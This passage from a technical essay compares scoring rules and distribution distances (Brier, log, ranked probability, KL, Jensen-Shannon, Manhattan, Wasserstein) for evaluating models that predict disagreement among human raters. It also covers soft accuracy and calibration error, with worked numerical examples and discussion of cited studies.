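Neither the Brier score nor the log score depends on the order of the categories. Suppose a rater gives an email 5 out of 5 for politeness. One model split its probability equally between 4 and 5, and another split it equally between 1 and 5. Both get a Brier score of 0.5 and a log score of 0.69, although 4 is much closer than 1 to the actual rating.

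The ranked probability score fixes this by working with cumulative probabilities. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, attribute it to a 1969 paper by Epstein. If *P_k* is the predicted share of ratings at or below *k* on a scale with *K* points, the score for a vote *i* is

RPS(*p*, *i*) = Σ (*P_k* − 1[*i* ≤ *k*])², for *k* from 1 to *K* − 1,

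where 1[*i* ≤ *k*] is 1 if the vote is at or below *k* and 0 if it is above. A scale from 1 to 5 has four such cut points. At each one, the formula asks for the probability of a yes/no event, "the rating is *k* or lower", and takes the squared error. That is a Brier score for the event, or half of one if the Brier sum runs over both "yes" and "no".

For the vote of 5, the model that split its probability between 4 and 5 is wrong only at the last cut point, where it gave a probability of 0.5 to "4 or lower", so it scores 0.25. The model that split its probability between 1 and 5 makes the same error at all four cut points and scores 1. The ranked probability score is strictly proper because the true cumulative share is the best prediction at every cut point, and those shares determine the distribution. The link between votes and soft labels also holds for this score. If *H_k* is the observed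 share of votes at or below *k*, the mean score over an item's votes is Σ (*P_k* − *H_k*)² + Σ *H_k*(1 − *H_k*).

Because the ranked probability score gives credit for near misses, it can rate a prediction that matches none of the raters as highly as one that matches half of them. If half of the raters give a comment 1 and the other half give it 5, a model that predicts a unanimous 3 averages 2, and so does a model that predicts a unanimous 5. Predicting the true split would average a better score of 1. Under the Brier score, the unanimous 5 does much better than the unanimous 3 (1.0 against 2.0), since it describes half of the raters. Developers testing whether a model can predict two opposing camps should not rely on the ranked probability score alone.

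Statisticians disagree about whether a score should give credit for near misses. Gneiting and Raftery recount José Bernardo's argument that only the probability given to the true value and its immediate surroundings should count. Such scores are called local, and under some technical conditions the log score and its rescaled versions are the only proper local scores. Atmospheric scientists have argued the opposite and developed scores that are sensitive to distance. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues for locality, and *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against using the ranked probability score for football results, which are ordered from home win through draw to away win.

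The Brier score is not local either. If a model gives 0.6 to entailment and a rater chooses entailment, the Brier score is 0.24 when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other two categories and 0.32 when it is all on one of them. The log score is the same in both cases. For ratings of politeness or offence, it makes sense for a score to take some account of the distance between ratings, because a rater who gives a 4 today might well give a 5 next week.

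Some sets of ratings are neither clearly ordered nor clearly unordered. Researchers could treat the DICES safety ratings as either, because "unsure" may be halfway between "yes" and "no", or it may mean that the rater didn't understand the conversation. Hilfiker and colleagues define a score for categories arranged in any network. This score reduces to the Brier score if every category is linked to every other, and to the ranked probability score if the categories form a chain.

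### Two wrong forecasts in opposite order

Suppose no model predicts the 62/25/13 split correctly. A confident model assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to entailment, neutral and contradiction, and a uniform model assigns one third to each.

| Prediction | Mean Brier score | Squared distance | Mean log score | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares (0.62, 0.25, 0.13) | 0.536 | 0 | 0.908 | 0 | 0.62 |
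| Confident (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 0.656 | 0.119 | 1.205 | 0.297 | 0.62 |
| Uniform (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.667 | 0.130 | 1.099 | 0.190 | 0.33 |

The accuracy of the uniform model follows Gneiting and Raftery's rule for ties, which divides the point among the answers tied for the highest predicted probability. Both proper scores rank the true shares first, as any proper score must. But the confident model is better than the uniform one by squared distance (0.119 against 0.130) and worse by KL divergence (0.297 against 0.190).

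This happens because the Brier score uses squared differences between probabilities, while KL divergence depends more on their ratios. The confident model gives entailment 0.28 too much and the uniform model gives it 0.29 too little, so their squared differences are almost equal. But the confident model gives contradiction less than a sixth of its true share, and its penalty for each contradiction vote is 3.9 nats, compared with 1.1 for the uniform model. The uniform model gives every category at least about half of its true share. If a model gives zero probability to an answer that even one rater chooses, its log score is infinite, whereas a Brier score cannot exceed 2.

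Properness guarantees that the true distribution gets the best expected score, but it doesn't determine how other predictions rank. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that this is unavoidable. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) finds no clear general criterion for preferring one proper score to another. No model predicts human judgements perfectly, so the ranking of models can depend on which proper score is used.

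It is less clear how often the order changes in practice. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had each forecast the same 21 yes/no questions about world events. The correlation between their Brier and log rankings was only 0.15. The forecaster ranked third by Brier score came last by log score because they tended to give extreme probabilities, some of which were wrong. The forecaster ranked fourth by Brier score came first by log score. This is a very small sample, and Merkle and Steyvers cite several earlier studies in which the common scores produced similar rankings.

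Different proper scores are more likely to rank methods in the same order when one method is clearly better. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compared ways of training classifiers to predict the distribution of votes, and checked the results with two additional proper scores. Training on soft labels and training on labels sampled from the votes still scored about the same, and training on the majority vote still scored substantially worse. A reversal like the one in the table requires two models that make different kinds of errors, such as one that is overconfident and one that is too cautious. A developer could realistically face this comparison, because a model trained on hard labels tends to be overconfident and the developer may try to correct it by flattening its output.

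The choice between the two scores should depend on which errors matter. The log score is better for detecting a model that ignores small minorities, but it is also more sensitive to mistaken votes. If everyone favours entailment but 5% of the votes are slips for neutral, a model that gives 0.999 to entailment and 0.001 to neutral predicts people's considered judgements almost exactly. Yet its KL divergence from the votes is 0.148, half that of the confident model in the table, while its squared distance is 0.005, about 4% of the confident model's. A large log penalty may therefore reflect slips as much as neglected opinions. Reporting both scores takes little extra work, and if they disagree, it helps to examine the votes for categories to which the model gave little probability.

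Another reason to report both is that developers often train the model on the log score, in the form of cross-entropy. Kohli acknowledges that a model trained on soft labels has been optimised for the same KL divergence used to evaluate it, while a model trained on hard labels has not. To check whether this determined the results, Kohli retrained the soft-label models on the votes of 80 of the 100 raters, tested every model against the votes of the other 20, and reached the same conclusions.

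### Whether these scores measure good decisions

Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, object that scores comparing a predicted distribution with the human one measure calibration "rather than decision quality". A company uses its model's probabilities to decide whether to show or withhold a reply, so a closer match to the votes is useful only if it improves those decisions.

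For yes/no ratings, a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish from 1989 provides much of the answer. Consider a company that withholds a reply whenever the predicted share of readers who would judge it unsafe exceeds a threshold *t*. This is the right policy if showing a reader an unsafe reply costs 1 − *t* and withholding a safe one costs *t*. The company that regarded the first error as four times as bad had a threshold of 0.2, with costs of 0.8 and 0.2. Schervish proved that, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes/no event adds up these costs over all possible thresholds, with some weight *w*(*t*) on each. If the prediction is *f*, then in the notation of Merkle and Steyvers the score is

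∫ (1 − *t*) *w*(*t*) d*t* from *f* to 1, if the vote is "unsafe";

∫ *t* *w*(*t*) d*t* from 0 to *f*, if the vote is "safe".

The first integral covers the thresholds at which a company would have shown the reply, and the second covers those at which it would have withheld the reply. Equal weight on all thresholds gives (1 − *f*)²/2 and *f*²/2, which is the Brier score up to a constant factor. A weight of 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)) gives −ln *f* and −ln(1 − *f*), the log score. That weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 but 101 at a threshold of 0.01, so the log score mainly suits decisions in which one error is far worse than the other. A scoring rule is strictly proper only if every range of thresholds has some weight, so accuracy, which puts all its weight on 0.5, is not strictly proper.

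So a proper score does measure decision quality, averaged over many decisions. But Kang and Mussmann have a point when only one decision matters. Suppose that 30% of readers would judge a reply unsafe, and a company withholds replies when the predicted share is above 0.2. The company should withhold this reply. A prediction of 0.90 would lead it to do so, but a prediction of 0.19 would not, even though 0.19 is much closer to the true share. The Brier score strongly favours 0.19 because it also covers thresholds between 0.30 and 0.90, where a prediction of 0.90 would lead a company to withhold the reply wrongly.

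A developer who knows roughly where the threshold lies can move the weight there. Merkle and Steyvers recommend considering a family of scores with *w*(*t*) = *t*^(α−1) (1 − *t*)^(β−1). For positive α and β, the weight centres on α/(α + β), so α = 2 and β = 8 would suit a threshold near 0.2. Increasing α and β by the same factor concentrates the weight further. The score remains strictly proper, but it becomes so flat away from the threshold that very different predictions score almost the same. With α = 30 and β = 90, for example, always predicting 0.5 would score almost the same as always predicting 0.85.

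Kang and Mussmann propose a different measure, normalised excess cost. It takes only the model's yes/no label and weights each error by how strongly the raters agreed. The cost of an error is the absolute value of

ln((votes for yes + 1)/(votes for no + 1)),

and the measure divides the total cost of the model's errors by the cost of getting every item wrong. With ten raters, an error on a unanimous item costs 2.40 and an error on a 6 to 4 split costs 0.34. On a large set of online comments rated for toxicity, one simple classifier had an error rate of 5.3% but a normalised excess cost of only 1.8%, because most of its errors were on comments that divided the raters.

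This measure is a useful correction to accuracy, but it does not replace a distributional score. A model that labels both the 3% reply and the 30% reply from the earlier example "safe" has no excess cost, although the company should withhold the second. Kang and Mussmann allow developers to substitute external costs, which would fix this case for that company but not for one with a different threshold. In their experiments, the measure ranked results much as the older scores did, with rank correlations of about 0.90 for the Brier score, 0.85 to 0.89 for log loss and 0.95 to 0.98 for the plain error rate. Only two of their four real datasets used human votes, so these figures are limited evidence about disagreement between people.

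Treating disagreement as a sign that an error matters less may also understate a system's failures when they affect groups with few members among the raters, as Kang and Mussmann acknowledge. For example, most Black raters called the chatbot's reply about the lynching tree unsafe. With 61 votes for "unsafe" and 35 for "safe", labelling it "safe" would incur a penalty of 0.54, about an eighth of the 4.57 for an error on an item where all 96 raters agreed.

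## Distances between predicted and observed distributions

Researchers with several votes per item usually compare the whole predicted distribution with the soft label and average the result over items. Two of these comparisons, the squared distance and the KL divergence, are equivalent to proper scores. Other common comparisons are not, and with few raters they can reward a model for predicting no minority when one exists.

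### Five distances and what they ignore

If *h* stands for the observed shares on an item and *p* for the predicted ones, the KL divergence is

KL(*h* ‖ *p*) = Σ *hᵢ* ln(*hᵢ*/*pᵢ*).

An answer that nobody chose adds nothing to this sum, so KL does not depend on how a model divides probability among such answers. Like the log score, KL is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose.

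The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing both distributions with their average, *m* = (*h* + *p*)/2:

JS(*h*, *p*) = ½ KL(*h* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same when *h* and *p* are swapped, and with base-2 logarithms it never exceeds 1. However, it barely penalizes a model for missing a minority opinion. If 10% of raters say no and the model gives "no" a probability of zero, the divergence is only 0.05. Some papers report the square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, under the same abbreviation, which makes small divergences look much larger.

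The Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences, Σ |*hᵢ* − *pᵢ*|. Half of it is the share of votes that would have to change for the two distributions to match. In the 62/25/13 example, the confident forecast of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 has a Manhattan distance of 0.56, so 28 of the 100 votes would have to change. An error of a given size counts the same in a large category as in a small one. Predicting 40% for a category that received 50% of the votes adds 0.10 to the distance, as does predicting zero for a category that received 10%.

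The Euclidean distance is √Σ (*hᵢ* − *pᵢ*)², the straight-line distance between the two lists of shares. One large error adds more to it than several small ones with the same total, which can produce odd results when there are many categories. Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024), in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, give an example with six categories, where the fifth gets 30% of the votes and the sixth gets 70%. A forecast spread evenly over the four categories that nobody chose has a Euclidean distance of 0.91. A forecast that puts everything on the fifth category has a larger distance, 0.99, although it correctly predicts 30% of the votes. The Manhattan distance more sensibly ranks the second forecast as closer, at 1.4 compared with 2.0 for the first.

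All four measures ignore the order of the categories. The Wasserstein distance takes it into account by treating probability as a pile of earth and calculating the least work, mass times distance, needed to turn one distribution into the other. On a rating scale this equals the sum of absolute differences between the cumulative shares,

Σ |*H_k* − *P_k*|, for *k* from 1 to *K* − 1.

The Wasserstein distance treats every step on the scale as equally large, so the step from "not at all" to "slightly" offensive counts as much as any other. With only two categories, it is half the Manhattan distance.

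The confident forecast scores better than the uniform one by squared distance and slightly better by Manhattan distance (0.56 against 0.57). It scores worse by KL divergence and by Jensen-Shannon divergence (0.084 against 0.069 bits for the latter).

### Why LeWiDi abandoned cross-entropy

The first two LeWiDi competitions used cross-entropy as their main measure for soft labels. In the 2025 edition, Leonardelli and colleagues replaced it with the Manhattan distance for the irony (MP) and language inference (VEN) datasets, and with the Wasserstein distance for the two datasets with ordinal ratings (Par and CSC). They cite Rizzi and colleagues, who found that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively and several of whom also organised the competition.

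That finding rests on a list of requirements for a good measure, which Rizzi and colleagues tested on ratings with two categories. Cross-entropy is KL plus the entropy of the votes, so subtracting that entropy leaves KL and fixes some of the failures. The table shows which ones.

| Requirement | Cross-entropy | KL | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping votes and prediction changes nothing (symmetry) | Fails | Fails | Meets |
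| Values stay within fixed limits | Only if software replaces zeros | Only if software replaces zeros | Meets |
| A direct route is never longer than a detour (triangle inequality) | Fails | Fails | Meets |
| If forecast A is closer to the votes than B is, A is closer to B than the votes are ("transitivity") | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Adding a constant to both shares does not increase the distance | Fails | Fails | Meets |
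| An exact match gets the best value for that item | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| A smaller error always costs less | Fails | Fails | Meets |
| All exact matches get the same value | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Multiplying both distributions by a constant scales the distance accordingly | Fails | Meets | Meets |

Subtracting the entropy of the votes from the cross-entropy gives the KL divergence, which fixes two of the failures. One is that a perfect forecast has a cross-entropy of 0.69 on a 50/50 split but 0.33 on a 90/10 split, whereas its KL divergence is zero on both. This difference never affected the competition's rankings, because the entropy of the votes is the same for every system.

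A more serious failure is that cross-entropy and KL divergence can give a worse score to the forecast that is closer to the votes. When votes split 90/10, a forecast of 100/0 is off by 10 percentage points and a forecast of 70/30 by 20. Rizzi and colleagues report cross-entropies of 2.76 for the first and 0.44 for the second. The true value for the first is infinite, and 2.76 is the result of replacing the zero with 10⁻¹². But the same reversal can occur without zeros. A forecast of 99/1 has a KL divergence of 0.144, compared with 0.116 for 70/30, although it is less than half as far from the votes. Whether this is a defect depends on the use. A forecast of 1% understates the minority tenfold, which matters if the minority consists of people who would find a reply unsafe.

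It is harder to see why a measure of prediction error should be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality. Votes and forecasts have different roles, and scoring a model doesn't require swapping them or comparing them through a third distribution. The "transitivity" requirement is too strong for any of the measures to meet. Rizzi and colleagues list the Manhattan distance as meeting it, but it fails when 50% of raters say yes and two forecasts put that share at 40% and 62%. The first forecast is closer to the votes, but the two forecasts are 22 points apart, which is further than either is from the votes.

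The last requirement also takes different forms. In *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) apply it to the values of the outcomes, so halving the gap between two ratings must reduce the distance between the distributions. KL and Manhattan both fail this version because they ignore how far apart the ratings are. Rizzi and colleagues multiply the probabilities instead.

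Rizzi and colleagues rescored the 2023 competition, whose four datasets all had two categories, and found that 79% of teams changed rank when Manhattan distance replaced cross-entropy, by 2.1 places on average. Subtracting the entropy from cross-entropy cannot change a ranking, so these changes must come from how the two measures treat errors, and probably in part from cross-entropy's very large penalties for predicted zeros. Only 2% of teams changed rank between Manhattan and Euclidean distance. With two categories these distances are proportional, so those changes presumably come from ties, rounding or invalid probabilities.

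For ratings with more than two categories, Rizzi and colleagues also require that a forecast with the right top category always score better than one with the wrong top category. Neither Manhattan nor Euclidean distance meets this requirement, which they count as a weakness. But the requirement conflicts with the aim of predicting a distribution. If the observed split is 51/49, a forecast of 100/0 would have to score better than one of 49/51, even though 49/51 is much closer.

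### Which distances are best at the true distribution

The requirements in the table treat the observed vote shares as the true shares. When the votes are a small sample, a distance also needs to be lowest, on average over all possible samples, when the prediction equals the population's true shares. The Manhattan distance does not meet this requirement.

Suppose that 20% of people would call a reply ironic and a researcher asks three of them. The sample contains no "yes" with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, one with probability 0.384, two with probability 0.096 and three with probability 0.008. A model that predicts 0% is off by 0, 0.333, 0.667 or 1, which averages 0.200. A model that predicts the true 20% has an average error of

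0.512 × 0.200 + 0.384 × 0.133 + 0.096 × 0.467 + 0.008 × 0.800 ≈ 0.205.

The model that predicts a minority share of 0% therefore scores better. Manhattan distances are twice these figures and Euclidean distances about 1.41 times, so both rank the two models the same way. Squared errors rank them correctly, at 0.053 for the model that predicts the true share and 0.093 for the one that predicts 0%.

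This happens because the average absolute error is lowest at the median of the possible sample shares, whereas the true share is their mean. Here the median is zero, because more than half of all samples contain no "yes". Predicting zero is best whenever (1 − *q*)ⁿ is above one half, where *q* is the true share and *n* the number of raters. This holds for true shares below 50% with one rater, 21% with three, 13% with five, 3% with 20 and 0.7% with 100. The affected range shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of raters, but MP has only about five votes per item.

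A theorem identifies the distances that avoid this. Banerjee, Guo and Wang (2005), in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor*, prove that the mean is the best prediction for every random quantity if the loss is a Bregman divergence and, under mild conditions, only then. To construct such a divergence, take any strictly convex curve *φ* and draw its tangent at the prediction *p*. The divergence is the vertical gap between the curve and that tangent at the observed share *h*:

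*D*(*h*, *p*) = *φ*(*h*) − *φ*(*p*) − *φ*′(*p*)(*h* − *p*).

Because a convex curve lies above its tangents, the gap is never negative. If the sample shares average *q*, then taking the mean of *D* over samples and rearranging gives

mean *D*(*h*, *p*) = *D*(*q*, *p*) + [mean *φ*(*h*) − *φ*(*q*)].

The prediction appears only in the first term, which is zero when *p* = *q*. The term in brackets measures the scatter of the samples, and no model can reduce it. The same argument works for several categories if a convex function of all the shares replaces the curve.

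Three of the distances used in this field pass this test. Setting *φ* to the sum of squared shares gives the squared Euclidean distance, and setting it to the sum of *x* ln *x* gives the KL divergence from the votes to the prediction. The sum of squared cumulative shares gives Σ (*H_k* − *P_k*)², the distance behind the ranked probability score. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) traces a related result in estimation theory to Savage and Gneiting, and calls a loss "consistent" if its expected value is lowest at the true mean.

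Manhattan, unsquared Euclidean, Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon all fail. For the first three, a worked example is better evidence than the theorem, because the converse requires some smoothness and absolute values have a kink at zero. *A Cramér-Rao Type Bound for Bayesian Risk with Bregman Loss* (2020), for instance, states the converse for functions with continuous second derivatives.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence fails less severely than the Manhattan distance. With one rater and a true share of 40%, a prediction of about 34% minimises the expected Jensen-Shannon divergence, while a prediction of 0% minimises the expected Manhattan distance. With five raters, the best prediction under Jensen-Shannon rises to about 39%.

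On a rating scale, the Wasserstein distance adds up the errors in the predicted share of people below each cut point between adjacent ratings. When few people rate each item, it can give a better score to a wrong forecast than to the true distribution. Suppose the true shares for ratings 1 to 5 are 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10%, and four people rate each item, as in Par. The forecast with the lowest expected distance is 0, 25, 50, 25 and 0%, which scores 0.54 on average, compared with 0.63 for the true distribution. A model could therefore lower its distance by about 15% with a forecast that leaves out the extreme ratings, which a fifth of people would give. About two thirds of the gain comes from the two outermost cut points. Only 10% of people fall beyond each one, and most samples of four include none of them, so predicting zero there lowers the average error from 0.131 to 0.100.

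These results also show that, under the theorem's conditions, no distance can meet all the requirements listed by Rizzi and colleagues. According to *Supervised Learning* (2020), the only symmetric Bregman divergences for a single share are multiples of the squared error. The squared error breaks the triangle inequality, since the squared error between 0 and 1 is 1, but those between 0 and 0.5 and between 0.5 and 1 add up to only 0.5. So, under these conditions, no distance for yes/no ratings can be symmetric, obey the triangle inequality and give the best average score to the true share. Giving up the triangle inequality is a small loss, because the squared Euclidean distance meets every other requirement in the table that the Manhattan distance meets. To replace cross-entropy, which can give infinite penalties, LeWiDi could have used squared distances for nominal ratings and squared cumulative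 distances for ordinal ones.

### KL in the other direction

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Singh and colleagues measure it from the votes to the prediction, which is the direction that passes the test, but one of their reasons for this choice is wrong. They say that for votes of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reverse divergence KL(*p* ‖ *h*) is lowest for the forecast 1, 0, 0. The reverse divergence for that forecast is ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51, while an exact match gives 0. In either direction, KL is zero only when the forecast matches the votes exactly.

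The collapse onto one answer that they describe can happen when a model cannot match its target. For example, fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks by minimising the reverse divergence will often place the curve over one of the peaks. A softmax output does not have this restriction, since it can come as close as needed to any distribution over the categories.

There are better reasons to avoid the reverse direction, KL(*p* ‖ *h*). Softmax gives every category some probability, so the divergence is infinite on any item where a category received no votes, which is common with five raters. Even without zeros, the forecast that minimizes the average divergence can differ from the average vote share. Suppose two panels of ten people judge the same item, and nine vote "yes" in one panel and five in the other. The average share is 70%, but a forecast of 75% minimizes the average reverse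 divergence.

### Training on the Wasserstein distance

The same flaw is more harmful when a developer trains on the distance, because training then moves the model towards the wrong optimum. Bellemare and colleagues analysed this for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts a model using small samples of data. In a yes/no example where each adjustment uses one vote, the average adjustment doesn't depend on the model's current prediction and keeps moving it towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer the true share. With five votes per adjustment and a true share of 90%, the prediction still ends up at 100%.

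Bellemare and colleagues prove that the adjustments become correct as the number of votes per sample grows without limit, but that for any fixed number of votes, the bias is large for some distribution. They propose instead the Cramér distance, which on a rating scale is Σ (*H_k* − *P_k*)². They show that among distances formed from powers of the cumulative differences, only the square gives adjustments that are correct on average.

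They then trained a neural network to predict the year a song was written from 90 numerical features. The network gave a probability to each year from 1922 to 2011. Training on the Cramér distance produced the lowest error on new songs, measured by both the root mean squared error in years and the Wasserstein distance. Training on the Wasserstein distance did significantly worse on both. Training on KL gave a slightly better log score than training on Cramér, as expected when a model is scored on the quantity it was trained on.

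This experiment supports the practical advice more strongly than the explanation. Each song has a single year, so the Wasserstein-trained network was scored on new songs with the same kind of quantity it had minimised in training. A wrong optimum therefore cannot by itself explain why the network did worse on that measure. The uninformative adjustments may also have made training less effective. Song years are facts rather than judgements, but a dataset with one rater per item poses the same mathematical problem.

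### When raters form two camps

When half the raters give a comment 1 and half give it 5, the ranked probability score is the same for a predicted unanimous 3 as for a predicted unanimous 1 or 5. The table shows the distances for this example, with Jensen-Shannon in bits.

| Forecast | KL | Jensen-Shannon | Manhattan | Squared Euclidean | Wasserstein | Squared cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
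| Everyone gives 3 | Infinite | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Everyone gives 1 | Infinite | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Half give 2, half give 4 | Infinite | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| A fifth give each rating | 0.92 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The forecasts "everyone gives 3" and "everyone gives 1" also tie under the Wasserstein distance. The observed cumulative share is one half at every cut point, and a unanimous forecast puts it at either 0 or 1, so the error at each cut point is one half whatever the unanimous rating is.

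Manhattan, Jensen-Shannon and squared Euclidean distances distinguish between those two forecasts, but they don't measure how near a miss is. Manhattan and Jensen-Shannon score "half give 2, half give 4" no better than "everyone gives 3", even though the first forecast correctly predicts two camps and misses each by a single point. When camps are likely, reporting the squared cumulative distance together with the squared Euclidean distance would cover both kinds of error.

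Different measures also rank actual language models differently. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models how urgently patients needed care, on a four-level scale from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. On 217 cases that divided a panel of physicians, it compared five answers from each model with the judgements of five physicians. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the lower Jensen-Shannon divergences, 0.252 in a range from 0.245 to 0.327, but the highest Wasserstein distance, 0.957. Its probabilities for each level were about as accurate as those of the better models, but its errors were further from the physicians' judgements on the scale. That difference matters in triage because sending an emergency patient home is worse than suggesting an appointment the next day. With five physicians per case, both measures also have the sampling flaw described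 above, so small differences between models mean little.

### Soft accuracy

Distances are hard to explain to people outside the field, and some researchers have looked for a measure that reads like ordinary accuracy. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, propose soft accuracy, which adds up the smaller of the observed and predicted shares in each category and averages the result over items:

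soft accuracy = Σ min(*hᵢ*, *pᵢ*).

The overlap between the confident forecast and the 62/25/13 split is 0.62 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.72, so the model predicts 72% of the judgements correctly. When the votes on every item are unanimous and the model gives one answer per item, this measure equals ordinary accuracy.

It is also the Manhattan distance in another form. The smaller of two numbers is half of their sum minus half of their difference, and both sets of shares sum to one. Hence

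soft accuracy = 1 − ½ × Manhattan distance.

The two measures always rank models identically, and soft accuracy has the same flaw with few raters. In the example with three raters and a true share of 20%, predicting 0% gives a higher expected soft accuracy (0.800) than predicting the true share (0.795).

When an item can have several labels, the shares no longer sum to one, and Kurniawan and colleagues use a soft version of the F1 score. For each label, they take the smaller of the observed and predicted shares. The score is twice the sum of these smaller shares, divided by the sum of all observed and predicted shares. Harju and Mesaros (2023), in *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall*, had earlier defined this score for recognising sounds in recordings. The organisers of the competition whose data they used had turned soft labels into yes/no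 labels at a threshold of 0.5, which left 6 of the 17 types of sound with too few positive examples to be evaluated. The soft score needs no threshold. It ranked their three trained systems in the same order as KL did, and the two measures also agreed on the order of three methods that generated random outputs.

Kurniawan and colleagues show that soft accuracy can never exceed 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and argue that the Jensen-Shannon score can look misleadingly high. If raters split evenly between two labels and the model predicts 20% and 80%, soft accuracy is 0.70 and the Jensen-Shannon score is 0.93. This is a fair point about presentation, but it is not evidence about which measure ranks models better.

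Kurniawan and colleagues tested this with practising lawyers. The data were descriptions of legal problems from people seeking help in Australia, each of which several lawyers had assigned to one or more of 33 areas of law. For each description, lawyers saw the distribution of their colleagues' votes and a model's prediction, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the more accurate one, both or neither. The researchers then correlated each measure with how often the lawyers chose the prediction, across about 25 combinations of language model and training method.

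The correlation was 0.69 for the Jensen-Shannon measure, 0.61 for soft micro F1 (the version that pools all labels) and 0.44 for ordinary micro F1. Only the first two were statistically significant. The Jensen-Shannon measure had the highest correlation, although the abstract says that the proposed soft metric "correlates best with human preference". With so few data points, the gap between 0.69 and 0.61 could easily be due to chance, so the study supports using a soft measure but doesn't show which of these two is better. It also covers only one dataset.

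Kurniawan and colleagues also trained models directly on their measures. On a small dataset of tweets about Brexit, a model trained to maximise soft accuracy predicted for every tweet that no raters would see hate speech. They attribute this to the imbalance between the categories, because the problem disappeared when the score weighted categories equally. Imbalance can have this effect because soft accuracy is based on absolute errors. If most tweets receive no votes for hate speech, the median share is zero, and a model that has not yet learned to tell tweets apart does best by predicting zero for all of them. Under squared error or cross-entropy, the same model would do best by predicting the average share.

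## Calibration, and whether a model is uncertain where people disagree

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, whereas proper scores and distances compare a prediction with the votes on one item at a time. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Developers check this because a company that acts on a model's confidence, for instance by sending a moderator the replies the model is unsure about, needs the percentages to be accurate.

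The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It takes the model's most probable category for each item and treats the probability of that category as the model's confidence. It then sorts the items into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*N*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|,

where *n_b* of the *N* items fall in bin *b*. Here is an example with 200 items.

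| Confidence | Items | Average confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.50 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.70 | 42 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.90 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.07. The model is too cautious in the lowest bin and too confident in the highest, and ECE counts both errors alike. ECE also doesn't measure how the model divides the remaining probability among the other categories. A stricter definition of calibration covers every category, but checking it requires many items with the same list of predicted probabilities, which real datasets seldom contain.

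### Why the correct split looks underconfident

Most uses of ECE count an answer as correct if it matches the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this makes no sense when people are divided. Suppose that raters split 62/25/13 on each of 100 items and a model predicts exactly those shares. Its top answer always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is only 62%. The ECE is therefore 0.38, and the model looks badly underconfident. It could reach an ECE of zero only by giving the majority label a probability of 100% on every item. Kohli makes the same criticism with the same split.

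To test this on real votes, Baan and colleagues scored an "oracle" that predicts the observed vote shares on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. Its ECE was 0.25, because the majority label received 75% of the votes on average. RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on SNLI's single labels, had an ECE of 0.14 despite being only 74% accurate. By ECE, an ordinary classifier therefore scored better than a perfect predictor of the votes.

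The problem is the majority label, not the binning. If a researcher drew one rater's vote at random for each of the 100 items, about 62 would be for entailment, so a confidence of 62% would be about right. For yes/no ratings, Leznik (2026) proposes a similar fix in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, comparing the average prediction in each bin with the average soft label. In a simulation with known probabilities, a perfect model scored exactly zero on this measure. Ordinary ECE used labels made by rounding each known probability to yes or no, and the same model's score stayed at 0.115 however large the sample.

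ECE averages the outcomes in a bin before comparing them with the predictions, so most of the errors on single outcomes cancel. Leznik's further argument, that ECE would penalise a correct prediction of 0.51 by about 0.5 whichever way a single outcome fell, is therefore mistaken. Elsewhere in the paper, Leznik accepts that a perfect model's ECE against sampled outcomes approaches zero as the amount of data grows.

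### Measuring calibration item by item

Baan and colleagues prefer to drop the bins and compare each prediction with the votes on that item. Their main measure, DistCE, is the total variation distance, which is half the Manhattan distance. They describe it as a proper scoring rule, but it has the same flaw as the Manhattan distance when there are few raters, though this hardly matters with 100 votes per item. EntCE is the entropy of the prediction minus the entropy of the votes, so a negative value means the model is more certain than people. RankCS is the share of items on which the model ranks all the categories in the same order as the votes.

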